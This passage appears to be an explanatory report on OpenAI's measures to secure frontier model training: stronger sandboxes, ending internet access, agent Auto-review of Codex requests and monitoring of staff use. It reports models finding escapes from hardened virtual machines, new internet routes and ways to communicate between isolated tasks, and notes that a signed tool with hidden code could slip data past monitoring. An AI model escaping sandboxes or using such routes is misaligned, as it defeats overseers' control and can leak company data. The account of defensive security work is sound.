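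OpenAI had already tightened its rules after the July incident. SecurityWeek reports that jobs running untrusted or model-written code must now use stronger sandboxes, and that an attacker who compromises one job should not be able to reach the internet through that job alone. The company also reduced standing privileges and removed potentially vulnerable shared services, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company announced in October that it was ending internet access during frontier training.

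OpenAI also uses its strongest models to attack its own barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what the models found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Malicious code might get out of other sandboxes in similar ways, including those used for germline execution, which depends on the same kind of isolation.

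When OpenAI staff use a new model for real work, it needs more access, including to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. Before granting this access, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions. It also generally requires employees who use Codex to turn on Auto-review. OpenAI explains that when Codex requests an action outside its sandbox, a second agent evaluates the request based on the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effects. The company considers it too burdensome to have people approve every such request. For agents that run continuously, OpenAI combines sandboxing and Auto-review with agent identities, activity monitoring and trusted services that control the agents.

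OpenAI monitors all staff use of its frontier models and pays particular attention to data leaving the company or going to unapproved destinations. A signed tool like the one Aun and colleagues built could be hard to catch this way, because its hidden code sends data to an approved destination without any instruction from the model.
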